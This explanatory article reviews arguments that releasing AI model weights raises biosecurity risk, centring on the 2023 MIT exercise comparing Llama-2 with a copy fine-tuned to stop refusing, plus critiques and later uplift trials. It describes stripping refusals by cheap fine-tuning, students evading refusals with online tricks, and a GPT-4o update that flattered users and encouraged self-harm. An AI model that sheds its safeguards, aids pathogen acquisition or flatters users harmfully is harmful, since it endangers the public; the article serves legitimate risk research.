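# Biosecurity arguments against releasing AI model weights, and the MIT pandemic-agent exercise

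## The MIT exercise and the case against releasing weights

Biosecurity arguments against open AI models start from the forecast that some future language models will know enough biology to help people obtain pandemic viruses. Proponents argue that a company that publishes such a model gives that help to everyone and cannot take it back. The best-known version of the argument dates from October 2023, when Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, described an exercise with volunteers who posed as bioterrorists. The volunteers questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, a language model that Meta had put online for anyone to download. The researchers had removed the safeguards from one version. No volunteer learned enough to obtain a pandemic virus, but the researchers concluded that releasing more capable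 models in the same way would spread the ability to do so. Critics attacked the exercise, other researchers ran controlled studies of whether language models help more than the internet does, and companies and governments considered the argument in making decisions.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model responds usefully to text. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in questions, the model is hosted, or closed. If the company lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight, whether or not the code and data behind it are public. The code and data usually are not public, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report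 2026*, so "open source" is a loose description of most open-weight models. Llama, for instance, comes with a restrictive licence and without its training code.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can add skills, such as legal drafting or fluency in a minority language. Developers also use it to train models to refuse harmful requests. However, someone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to remove those refusals while keeping the model's knowledge.

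The developer of a hosted model can filter questions and answers, check who its customers are, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported disrupting misuse in seven areas, including biology, between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company described five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development. It banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

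None of this works on a downloaded copy. The user can switch off any filter that came with the model, and the developer does not see the user's questions. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined user can find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that was drawing more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could not roll back that model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published on the day of release, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

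The biosecurity risks of releasing weights have to outweigh the benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so universities, small firms and poorer countries can build on such models only if somebody releases them. Users of open models can also keep sensitive data on their own machines. Release helps safety research too. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent researchers could examine a near-frontier system without asking permission.

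### The classroom forerunner

Esvelt had organized a smaller exercise earlier in 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a session of an MIT course, Safeguarding the Future, in which non-scientists had to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. ("Dual-use" knowledge serves both legitimate research and people who mean harm.) Emily Soice, the first author, later led the October event.

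Three groups, each with three or four students and instructors, had one hour for the exercise. No one with graduate training in the sciences took part, though the students had already heard experts lecture on biological risk. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, which included GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open-source models. Members could use search engines on their own devices. At the end, the groups reported what they had found and how much coaxing the chatbots had needed. The paper is based on those reports.

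Together, the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic viruses. They also described reverse genetics (producing a virus from its known genetic sequence), pointed to published protocols, and answered questions about equipment and outside laboratories. Two groups occasionally met refusals, which they got past with tricks already circulating online, and the third met none.

Soice and colleagues concluded from this that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. They acknowledged that the session was a qualitative classroom exercise, unlike rigorous, pre-registered experiments that repeat their prompts and keep detailed records. They also conceded that no chatbot could yet enable a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic, and certainly not in an hour. They attributed this less to the chatbots' weaknesses than to a shortage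 of suitable publicly known viruses, since none of the four was especially likely to cause a pandemic that an untrained person could start. No group tried the task with search engines alone, so the session did not measure what the chatbots added.

Soice and colleagues proposed outside evaluation of new models before release, universal screening of synthetic DNA, and removal of the most dangerous publications from training data. They said little about open models, but hoped that open-source communities would adopt safeguards voluntarily, because a single case of mass death would lead to extremely harsh regulation. The October exercise challenged that hope, since safeguards do little good if the next person to download the model can remove them.

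### Base and Spicy

Gopal and colleagues gave 17 participants with varied backgrounds in biology between one and three hours to find out how to obtain and release the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which scientists have since reconstructed. Participants entered their prompts into two chatbots side by side. One, "Base", was Llama-2-70B with Meta's refusals in place, and the other, "Spicy", was a copy that the team had fine-tuned to stop refusing.

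The instructions told participants to be openly malicious, although a competent terrorist would hide their intent, because models in 2023 did not refuse harmful requests reliably, as the classroom session had shown. Had participants disguised their purpose, Base would probably have answered some of their questions, and the comparison would have mixed up the quality of Meta's safeguards with the effect of removing them. Even a mediocre safeguard can catch an openly malicious request, so Base could stand in for a future model with perfect safeguards, one that detects bad intentions however well the user hides them. Spicy represented the same model after someone with the weights had spent a little time removing those safeguards.

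The authors chose the 1918 virus as a precaution. Its descendants still circulate, and exposure to them gives people today some immunity to it. The authors put the chance that the virus would fail to spread if someone released it now at about 95%. They could therefore work with a real pandemic virus and publish their conclusions without drawing attention to anything more dangerous. Even so, the remaining risk is large. Soice and colleagues had calculated in June that a 5% chance of a pandemic with a tenth of the historical fatality rate amounts to a million expected deaths, which implies roughly 20 million deaths if the virus did spread.

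To evaluate the sessions, Esvelt outlined the possible routes to the virus and made a checklist, and other team members reviewed the chat logs. The team published a few selected responses but withheld the complete logs as an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause serious harm. Readers with a legitimate interest could ask for more. This policy is defensible for this subject, but it means outsiders cannot check the scoring from the published paper.

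Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. Base almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, for example by summarising scientific papers, suggesting search terms and estimating a budget. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful than Base. Nobody obtained enough information to acquire the virus, although one participant came very close.

Spicy also frequently got scientific facts and citations wrong or made them up, and participants wasted considerable time on its false answers. When participants failed to get a key piece of information, the researchers questioned Spicy themselves to see whether it could provide it. From these sessions, they judged that Spicy could take a user along the most accessible route in half an hour if the user could recognise and ignore its errors. The researchers could do that because they knew the right answers,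 but novices, the people the argument is about, mostly could not. The half-hour figure estimates what the model contained, so the participants' sessions are a better guide to what a novice could get out of it in 2023.

The gap between Base and Spicy shows the effect of refusals. Both came from the same original model, but Spicy would answer openly malicious prompts and Base would not, so it would have been very surprising if participants had preferred Base. The result does show that cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals and leaves a working assistant, which some readers in 2023 may have doubted. But the exercise did not measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. That would have required a second group with the same task and web access but no language model. Without one, the exercise could not establish that Spicy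 was any better than a search engine.

### From the exercise to the conclusion

Gopal and colleagues did not claim that Llama-2 had put pandemics within anyone's reach. Their claim was about later models, a point that they set out to make plainer in a revision of the paper. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Future language models will be good enough tutors to guide people without expertise towards obtaining pandemic viruses.
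2. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal safeguards, and can do so cheaply.
3. Releasing the weights of such a model therefore makes the tutor available without the refusals, to everybody, for good.

They therefore concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developer has safeguarded the models. The exercise is directly relevant to the second step of this argument, but the first step is an extrapolation.

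The authors granted that the information was already online and in print, but they stressed convenience. People ask chatbots about things they could have looked up, because a chatbot simplifies the material and saves them from searching through dozens of pages. If a tutor with broad expertise makes well-meaning biologists more productive, it can presumably do the same for a malicious one. The authors added that how easy and feasible a plan appears affects whether people attempt it. A model might therefore increase the number of attempts even where it does little to improve their quality. The exercise did not test this, since its participants were only pretending and were given their goal.

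*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published in the same month as the classroom paper, explains more fully how such tutoring might matter. A language model can combine many sources, pitch its explanation at the reader's level and bring up variables that the user did not know to ask about. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, whose biological weapons programme failed. One hypothesis is that it failed partly because its lead scientist, a virologist with a doctorate, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A patient tutor could correct that kind of misunderstanding. The paper leaves open whether the models of 2023 taught such topics better than search engines did.

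The forecast that models, including open ones, would improve has held up well. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, while Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Anyone can now download a model far ahead of the GPT-4 generation that the MIT students used, and within three to six months open models may be able to teach whatever the leading hosted models can teach now. However, the index covers general ability, so it cannot show whether a novice would get further towards obtaining a virus with such a model than without one.

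The MIT team supported the second step with a cost comparison. Fine-tuning Spicy cost about $200, while training Llama-2-70B had cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million, or 15,000 to 30,000 times as much. A great many people can afford to modify a capable model that very few organisations could build. Other people had already fine-tuned the safeguards out of some open models within days of their introduction. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer can hope only to make the work laborious.

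A refusal safeguard leaves the knowledge in the model, but in their June paper Soice and colleagues had suggested keeping it out of the training data, because a model cannot disclose or reason from what it never learned. They estimated that developers could eliminate nearly all of the risk by excluding under 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, though this would make the models somewhat less useful in virology and neighbouring fields. Unlike refusals, such a gap would survive the release of the weights, though an attacker could still try to fill it with further training.

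Later work partly supports the idea. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may damage beneficial abilities. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and one in which a version of filtering made no difference to gpt-oss. The October paper's conclusion is meant to hold no matter how robust the safeguards are, but the experiment supports it only for refusals, the one kind of safeguard the researchers tried to remove.

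Gopal and colleagues said they profoundly regretted their findings. Several of them write open-source software, and they described themselves as outspoken proponents of transparent technology. They nevertheless opposed releasing future weights, and they compared the case to nuclear reactors. Letting everyone experiment with reactors could plausibly improve the design, they wrote, but societies still do not share access to them. They argued that past a certain level of destructive power, the benefits of spreading a dual-use technology do not justify the predictable misuse. They accepted that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level but were confident that future ones would, and they proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes that follow.

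The analogy illustrates a principle that few people would reject outright, but it doesn't help find the threshold. The comparison is also imperfect. Weights are much harder to contain than a reactor, because anyone who has them can quickly copy them and post them online. But a reactor is dangerous in itself, whereas a model produces text that somebody still has to turn into a virus in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological materials. The MIT participants did none of this lab work, which takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions convey badly.

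## Objections to the exercise and the authors' replies

Readers criticised the MIT exercise as soon as it appeared, mainly because no group had attempted the task with only a search engine. The fullest critique was *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. 1a3orn was already checking a policy paper's citations on open models and bioterrorism when Gopal and colleagues published the exercise. One of the MIT authors, who was not speaking for the whole team, replied in the comments, conceding most of the criticism of the experiment but standing by the forecast about future models.

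### Substitutes and obstacles

1a3orn proposed two tests for whether the danger of biological weapons could justify a ban on powerful open models. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model can or will provide information that people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Stopping chatbots from explaining gunpowder, for instance, would achieve nothing because encyclopedias explain it too. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that a lack of information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. If knowledge made up only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that supplied all of it would remove only that 0.1%.

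The 0.1% is an illustration, but 1a3orn had a real argument in mind. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that one step in developing a highly destructive agent is vastly harder than all the others, and that advances in AI do not make it easier. If that is right, only a well-funded group that set out to do harm could succeed, not amateurs with chatbots. However, Montague reasons from theory because data are lacking, and deals with agents that are new to the people defending against them. The MIT volunteers were looking for a known virus, so the argument doesn't settle their case.

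An invented example shows why the hardest step matters so much. Suppose a plot has four steps, all of which must succeed, and an untrained group has a 90% chance of completing step A, then 80% for B, 50% for C and 1% for D. The group's chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0036, or about one in 280. The table shows how different kinds of help would change that chance.

| Help from a model | A | B | C | D | Whole plot | Change |
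|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 50% | 1% | 0.36% | – |
| Perfect help with A | 100% | 80% | 50% | 1% | 0.40% | 1.1 times |
| Perfect help with A, B and C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1.00% | 2.8 times |
| Partial help with D | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 3.60% | 10 times |
| A little help with everything | 95% | 90% | 75% | 2% | 1.28% | 3.6 times |

Perfect help with the easiest step barely raises the chance of success, and even perfect help with three steps cannot raise it above 1%, because step D still fails 99 times in 100. Partial help with D makes success ten times as likely. The last row is closer to what the MIT authors had in mind, since a general tutor could improve a group's chances a little at every stage. If ten times as many groups try, the expected number of successes also rises tenfold, even if the model has made none of them more competent.

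Nobody knows the real figures, and the MIT exercise could not supply them.

### The missing control group

1a3orn replaced language models with "Google search" in the paper's passage about the convenience of chatbots, and imagined somebody publishing it in a world where good web search had arrived only in 2020. Search also simplifies things for non-experts and saves them from combing through printed journals, yet few people would want to outlaw it. The parody shows that convenience alone doesn't justify a ban. It doesn't show whether chatbots are so much more convenient than search engines that the comparison no longer holds, and a control group would have helped to find out.

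The author who replied beneath the essay agreed that a search-only control group would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed one before the exercise and decided against it, but the author did not say why. The author also accepted that, without a control, the paper does not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. The team was considering running a control group afterwards, which was still possible because the paper left out most details of how to obtain the virus.

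But the author thought the critics misunderstood what people use language models for. Models are useful less for reciting facts than as a cheap expert who can explain a concept or the finer points of an experiment. When the author started out in a synthetic biology laboratory, most questions were ones to ask a senior graduate student, and a chatbot could probably answer them now. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have practically no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years. Anyone unwilling to take that bet would have to explain why weapons research should be different.

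The authors also maintained that a plan that looks feasible will attract more attempts. Someone who wanted to cause mass harm might decide, after a couple of hours with an uncensored model, that biology was worth the time and money.

1a3orn expected language models to speed up laboratory work roughly as Excel does, and thought that making everyone's work 40% faster, including terrorists', would probably be good for the world. 1a3orn also pointed out that a user can phrase more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions innocently, and a hosted model will then answer them too. This is a serious problem for the MIT argument, which depends on hosted models refusing help that released models give. The developer of a hosted model can still watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but the exercise did not test this protection.

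### Answers that a novice cannot check

The authors' half-hour estimate assumed a user who could recognise and ignore Spicy's errors. Critics also objected to this condition, arguing that a person with that much knowledge hardly needs the model.

One author admitted being quite uncertain whether Llama-2's usefulness outweighed its errors, compared with Google. But AI companies were working hard to reduce false answers, and the author was confident they would make a lot of progress.

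This reply has some force, because small improvements in accuracy can matter a great deal to someone who cannot check the answers. Suppose a plan depends on 50 separate answers and a single false one ruins it. If each answer is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 0.5%. At 99%, it is about 60%. The odds are better in real projects, since people notice failures and try again, but a modest gain in accuracy could still turn a model that is useless to a novice into a useful one. The 2023 exercise could not show when that would happen.

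### The extra training on virology papers

In the first version of the paper, the authors reported that they had removed Spicy's refusals and also trained it on virology papers. 1a3orn and others objected that the authors were blaming the model for information that came from these openly available papers. In the revised version of 1 November 2023, the authors stated that training on the papers had made no appreciable difference to Spicy's performance. 1a3orn was unimpressed, because the authors had not included an experiment comparing Spicy with a model that had its refusals removed but had not been trained on the papers. It looked as though the authors had edited the paper to escape a criticism.

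An author explained online that the team had made such a comparison. They had used prompts to get past the original Llama-2's refusals, then compared how much of the route it and Spicy each revealed. They had tried the virology training because they thought a future attacker might do the same, and were surprised that it did not help substantially. So the statement had a basis, but readers have to take it on trust because the results of the comparison were not published.

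1a3orn concluded from the revision that a developer could leave virology out of a model from the start and then release it safely. If training on virology papers adds so little, the argument goes, nobody could put the missing knowledge back. One negative result is too little evidence for that. The virology training cost about $20, and the model already had some knowledge of the subject. A more determined attacker could spend far more, and later studies of filtered training data have had mixed results.

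### Two claims in one paper

Jeff Kaufman, a colleague of the authors at SecureBio, liked much of the paper but thought it was undecided about its message. In a personal post, *Public Weights?* (2023), he separated two claims:

1. Publishing a model's weights is dangerous because other people can easily remove its safeguards.
2. Once the safeguards are gone, current models already help people get the key information needed to cause a pandemic.

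Kaufman thought the paper demonstrated the first claim pretty well. For the second, he wanted a follow-up study with a group that had no language model. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse than the volunteers had, but a prediction market on the question put the probability at 17%.

The contrast between Base and Spicy supports the claim about safeguards, but the volunteers weren't needed to show it. As Kaufman noted, the researchers could have asked Spicy whether it would answer. The volunteers' sessions were relevant to the claim about present-day help, but they could not establish it without a control group. The forecast about future models is a third, separate claim.

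1a3orn similarly complained that if the authors' conclusion was about future models, they should have argued for it directly, and the experiment was beside the point. The author who replied called this "not an unreasonable criticism" and accepted that the team might have conveyed the same view without the exercise, but thought policymakers would have found the point less clear if the paper had reported only that experts could get a model to describe the route. The reply is a candid defence of the exercise as a demonstration, but it also helps explain why critics considered the paper advocacy.

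Commenters beneath the essay accused both sides of switching between present and future models when it suited them. One said nobody serious believed that current chatbots pose a significant biological threat, and was frustrated that defenders of open models kept attacking the idea. Another replied that an author of the MIT paper had claimed that same week that the release of Llama-2 had harmed everyone on Earth. The authors conceded that they had not made the distinction clear enough, so they revised the wording.

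The author who replied to 1a3orn also found an inconsistency in the essay. 1a3orn had argued that any case for a ban must count the benefits of open models. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, so if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh the harm of even a hundred such attacks. But the models of 2023 could do little to cure cancer, so 1a3orn was counting the benefits of future models while judging their dangers largely by what current ones could do. A model good enough at biology to help cure cancer could probably help with viruses as well. The author also objected to the choice of anthrax, because the team was concerned about an agent that could start a pandemic from a single release.

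### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The strongest evidence that 1a3orn found for the danger came from Anthropic, which had worked with biosecurity experts who spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information out of its models. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that models without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone, and that the effect was probably small but growing fast. It did not publish the data, so outsiders could not tell what it meant by "small", or whether the experts had spent a comparable amount of time searching the internet. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements some evidence, but not enough to base a law on.

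The MIT team had also withheld its full chat logs. The author who replied would not discuss in detail why doing harm with biology might be easier than critics assumed, because a public discussion could help someone do it. The author sympathised with readers who found this frustrating. This secrecy is reasonable if the danger is real, but people who had overestimated the danger would have the same reasons to keep quiet, so the secrecy is weak evidence that the danger is real.

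Researchers can avoid describing a route to a virus and still report how many people took part, what resources each group had, how the judges scored the results and how the groups compared. Concern about information hazards therefore explains why the chat logs are missing, but not why the exercise had no control group.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Gopal and colleagues argued that the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, would probably not hold the developer responsible, even if it passed without an exemption for open models. If a terrorist used an altered copy of a model to start a pandemic, the Act would probably hold responsible whoever had altered and reposted it, quite possibly someone anonymous. They proposed a rule modeled on those for nuclear power, under which a plant's owner pays for any damage the plant causes, regardless of fault. A developer who released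 a model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, would be liable for any catastrophe to which the model foreseeably contributed, if the deaths or economic damage exceeded a threshold set by law.

The developer would have to insure against this, and releasing weights without insurance would carry severe criminal penalties. Premiums would depend on what the model could do. Insurers would charge less when they were less uncertain, so developers would have an incentive to hire the best outside evaluators. Lawmakers could also cap the liability, as the United States does for nuclear operators under the Price-Anderson Act.

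1a3orn considered the insurance requirement effectively a ban, arguing that if the government had demanded such insurance for open-source software in 1995, developers would never have released 99.9% of it. Another critic asked why AI companies should be liable when search engines are not. One author replied that insurance would be far cheaper for a model that robust evaluations had shown to be safe, but acknowledged that such evaluations needed much more work.

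A rough calculation suggests how much insurance for a dangerous model might cost. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models that significantly help amateurs would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Most of these deaths come from an added chance of somewhat more than 0.1% a year of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. But if, for illustration, the law valued each death at $1 million, the fair premium would be $100 billion a year. No developer would pay that to give a model away. A cap would lower the premium but leave the public to bear most of the loss.

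Compulsory insurance would therefore effectively ban any model that insurers believed could help amateurs, which is more or less what its proponents want. A model with no relevant ability would cost almost nothing to insure. 1a3orn's objection is strongest for models between these extremes. No AI-assisted pandemic has ever happened, so insurers would have no record of losses on which to base premiums, and they might charge prohibitive amounts for harmless models because nobody could prove them harmless.

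### The critique in general form

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the substitution objection into a general six-step method for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what the internet, textbooks and existing models already allow. Researchers should identify the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the defences that exist without them, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of different dangers and found six of the studies incomplete.

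Kapoor and colleagues judged that the MIT paper had clearly identified its threat and partly described existing defences, but had not carried out the other four steps. It made no comparison with information on the internet, did not examine how easily people could get past the safeguards of closed models, and offered no evidence that liability and insurance would work. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but is insufficient on its own to show that open models increase the risk.

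The framework does not always favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to faked sexual images of real people, they found that open models added considerable risk, and they could point to actual victims. Evidence of that kind builds up case by case, but the first evidence of harm from a pathogen might be a pandemic, and by then nobody could recall the weights. The framework also does not weigh benefits against risks, so, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot establish on its own whether a company should release a model.

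1a3orn's blocker test has a counterpart in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the published research. Peppin and colleagues criticised the June classroom paper for lacking an internet baseline and found no statistically significant benefit in the early controlled trials that reported their statistics. They knew of no study linking better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack. They therefore called for "whole-chain" analysis, examining how a model affects every stage, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, instead of testing only its biological knowledge.

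Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials, and they treat this small number as a barrier to attacks. The estimate is based partly on testimony that Esvelt gave to the US Senate in 2022. Esvelt and his co-authors fear that expert tutors will make the number much larger.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack, but warned that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that later models would. The trials they reviewed had tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. By the time they published, OpenAI had reported that its newer research tool, deep research, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

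## Do language models help more than the internet?

By the end of January 2024, two organisations had published trials with the internet-only control group that the MIT exercise lacked. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from language models. A 2026 study found that models help novices a good deal with written biology questions, but the evidence that they help in a laboratory is much weaker.

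### The trials of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, reports the first trial, which was run by RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three researchers each planned a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two had the internet and a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology or security scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and RAND combined the biological and operational scores into one measure of viability.

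Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and plans written with only the internet averaged 3.52. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the 12 plans reached the range RAND called satisfactory. However, there were only four internet-only plans, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain of half a point.

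A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added a team skilled at getting past refusals, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. However, fewer experts judged that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success to careful reading of academic papers. Two other teams, with little knowledge of biology or language models, scored only 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model.

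The models RAND tested also had their safeguards on. Teams using one of them complained that it refused so many questions they went back to searching the internet. The MIT argument is about models that someone has modified not to refuse, so RAND's result is only weak evidence for or against it.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Everyone did five written tasks on different stages of creating a biological threat, and the graders did not know who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy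 by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students.

Neither gain was statistically significant, but this depended on the threshold OpenAI chose. OpenAI had compared the groups on many tasks and measures, and it set a stricter threshold for each comparison because the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look impressive by luck. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The stricter threshold protects against false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that failing to notice a dangerous model could be far worse than a false alarm.

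The experts may have gained more because they asked better questions, or because their version of GPT-4 never refused. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

### Novices on screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The study, by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some used only the internet, while others could also consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

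Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a smaller factor, from about 5% to over 17%, because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices gave roughly 1 right answer for every 19 wrong ones without models, and 1 for every 5 with them.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Experts without models scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. The result also rests on many answers from few people, since just ten people answered all the short questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each.

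On one set of problems, a long virology task, the model group did no better than the internet group, scoring 53% against 58%. Participants had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of searching the literature. If so, much of the models' usual benefit may come from finding the right source, which is close to what the MIT paper meant by convenience. But this explanation is tentative, because the task's instructions were accidentally incomplete and some models refused to help.

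The models often did better on their own than novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. The novices evidently had trouble getting the best answers from the models or recognising them, so they could do better as they learn to use the models, even if the models stay the same.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

To test practical work rather than the ability to answer questions, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest wet-lab trial so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and held 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet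 and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no protocols or teacher. The three core tasks, which together modelled reverse genetics, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff tested the samples without knowing which group they came from.

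Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 0.79, which would mean that models slightly reduced success. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If 6.6% is the true rate with the internet alone, the top of that range is a success rate of about 17% with models.

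The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Suppose ten people with models had completed the core tasks, twice as many as the five without. The groups were almost the same size, so if models made no difference, each of the 15 successes would be about equally likely to come from either group, like the toss of a coin. Fifteen tosses give ten or more heads about 15% of the time, and the exact test that Active Site used gives 14%. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%, so even twice as many successes would not have been statistically significant. The table applies the same test to other possible results.

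| Successes with models (of 77) | Successes without (of 76) | Risk ratio | Chance of at least this many with models if they have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (actual result) | 5 | 0.79 | 76% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.97 | 14% |
| 12 | 5 | 2.37 | 6% |
| 13 | 5 | 2.57 | 4% |

The model group would have needed 13 successes for a statistically significant result. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They later calculated that if models doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only 36% of the time. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, but better evidence against the very large effects some people feared.

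The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, which also included pipetting and measuring RNA. The combined results suggested that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of some benefit. The interval still includes the possibility of no benefit, and the analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

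People with models did get further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each one except the final step of assembling DNA. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the model group was about six days faster on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. A real attacker might have more than eight weeks, so getting further could eventually lead to finishing, but the attacker might also get stuck at a harder step.

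### Bad advice and unskilled hands

Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for why good answers on screen don't translate into success in the laboratory. A novice may still fail to keep cells free of contamination after a model explains how. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show people what to do with their hands. Anthropic has argued that a sufficiently advanced model could supply otherwise tacit knowledge and help in real time, which a website cannot do. Participants in the trial had that kind of help for eight weeks and came to believe it was less useful.

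But tacit knowledge doesn't explain the pattern of results very well. Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Assembling DNA involves more computer work, such as choosing the right pieces from a supplied set, and the models often gave wrong answers on that task.

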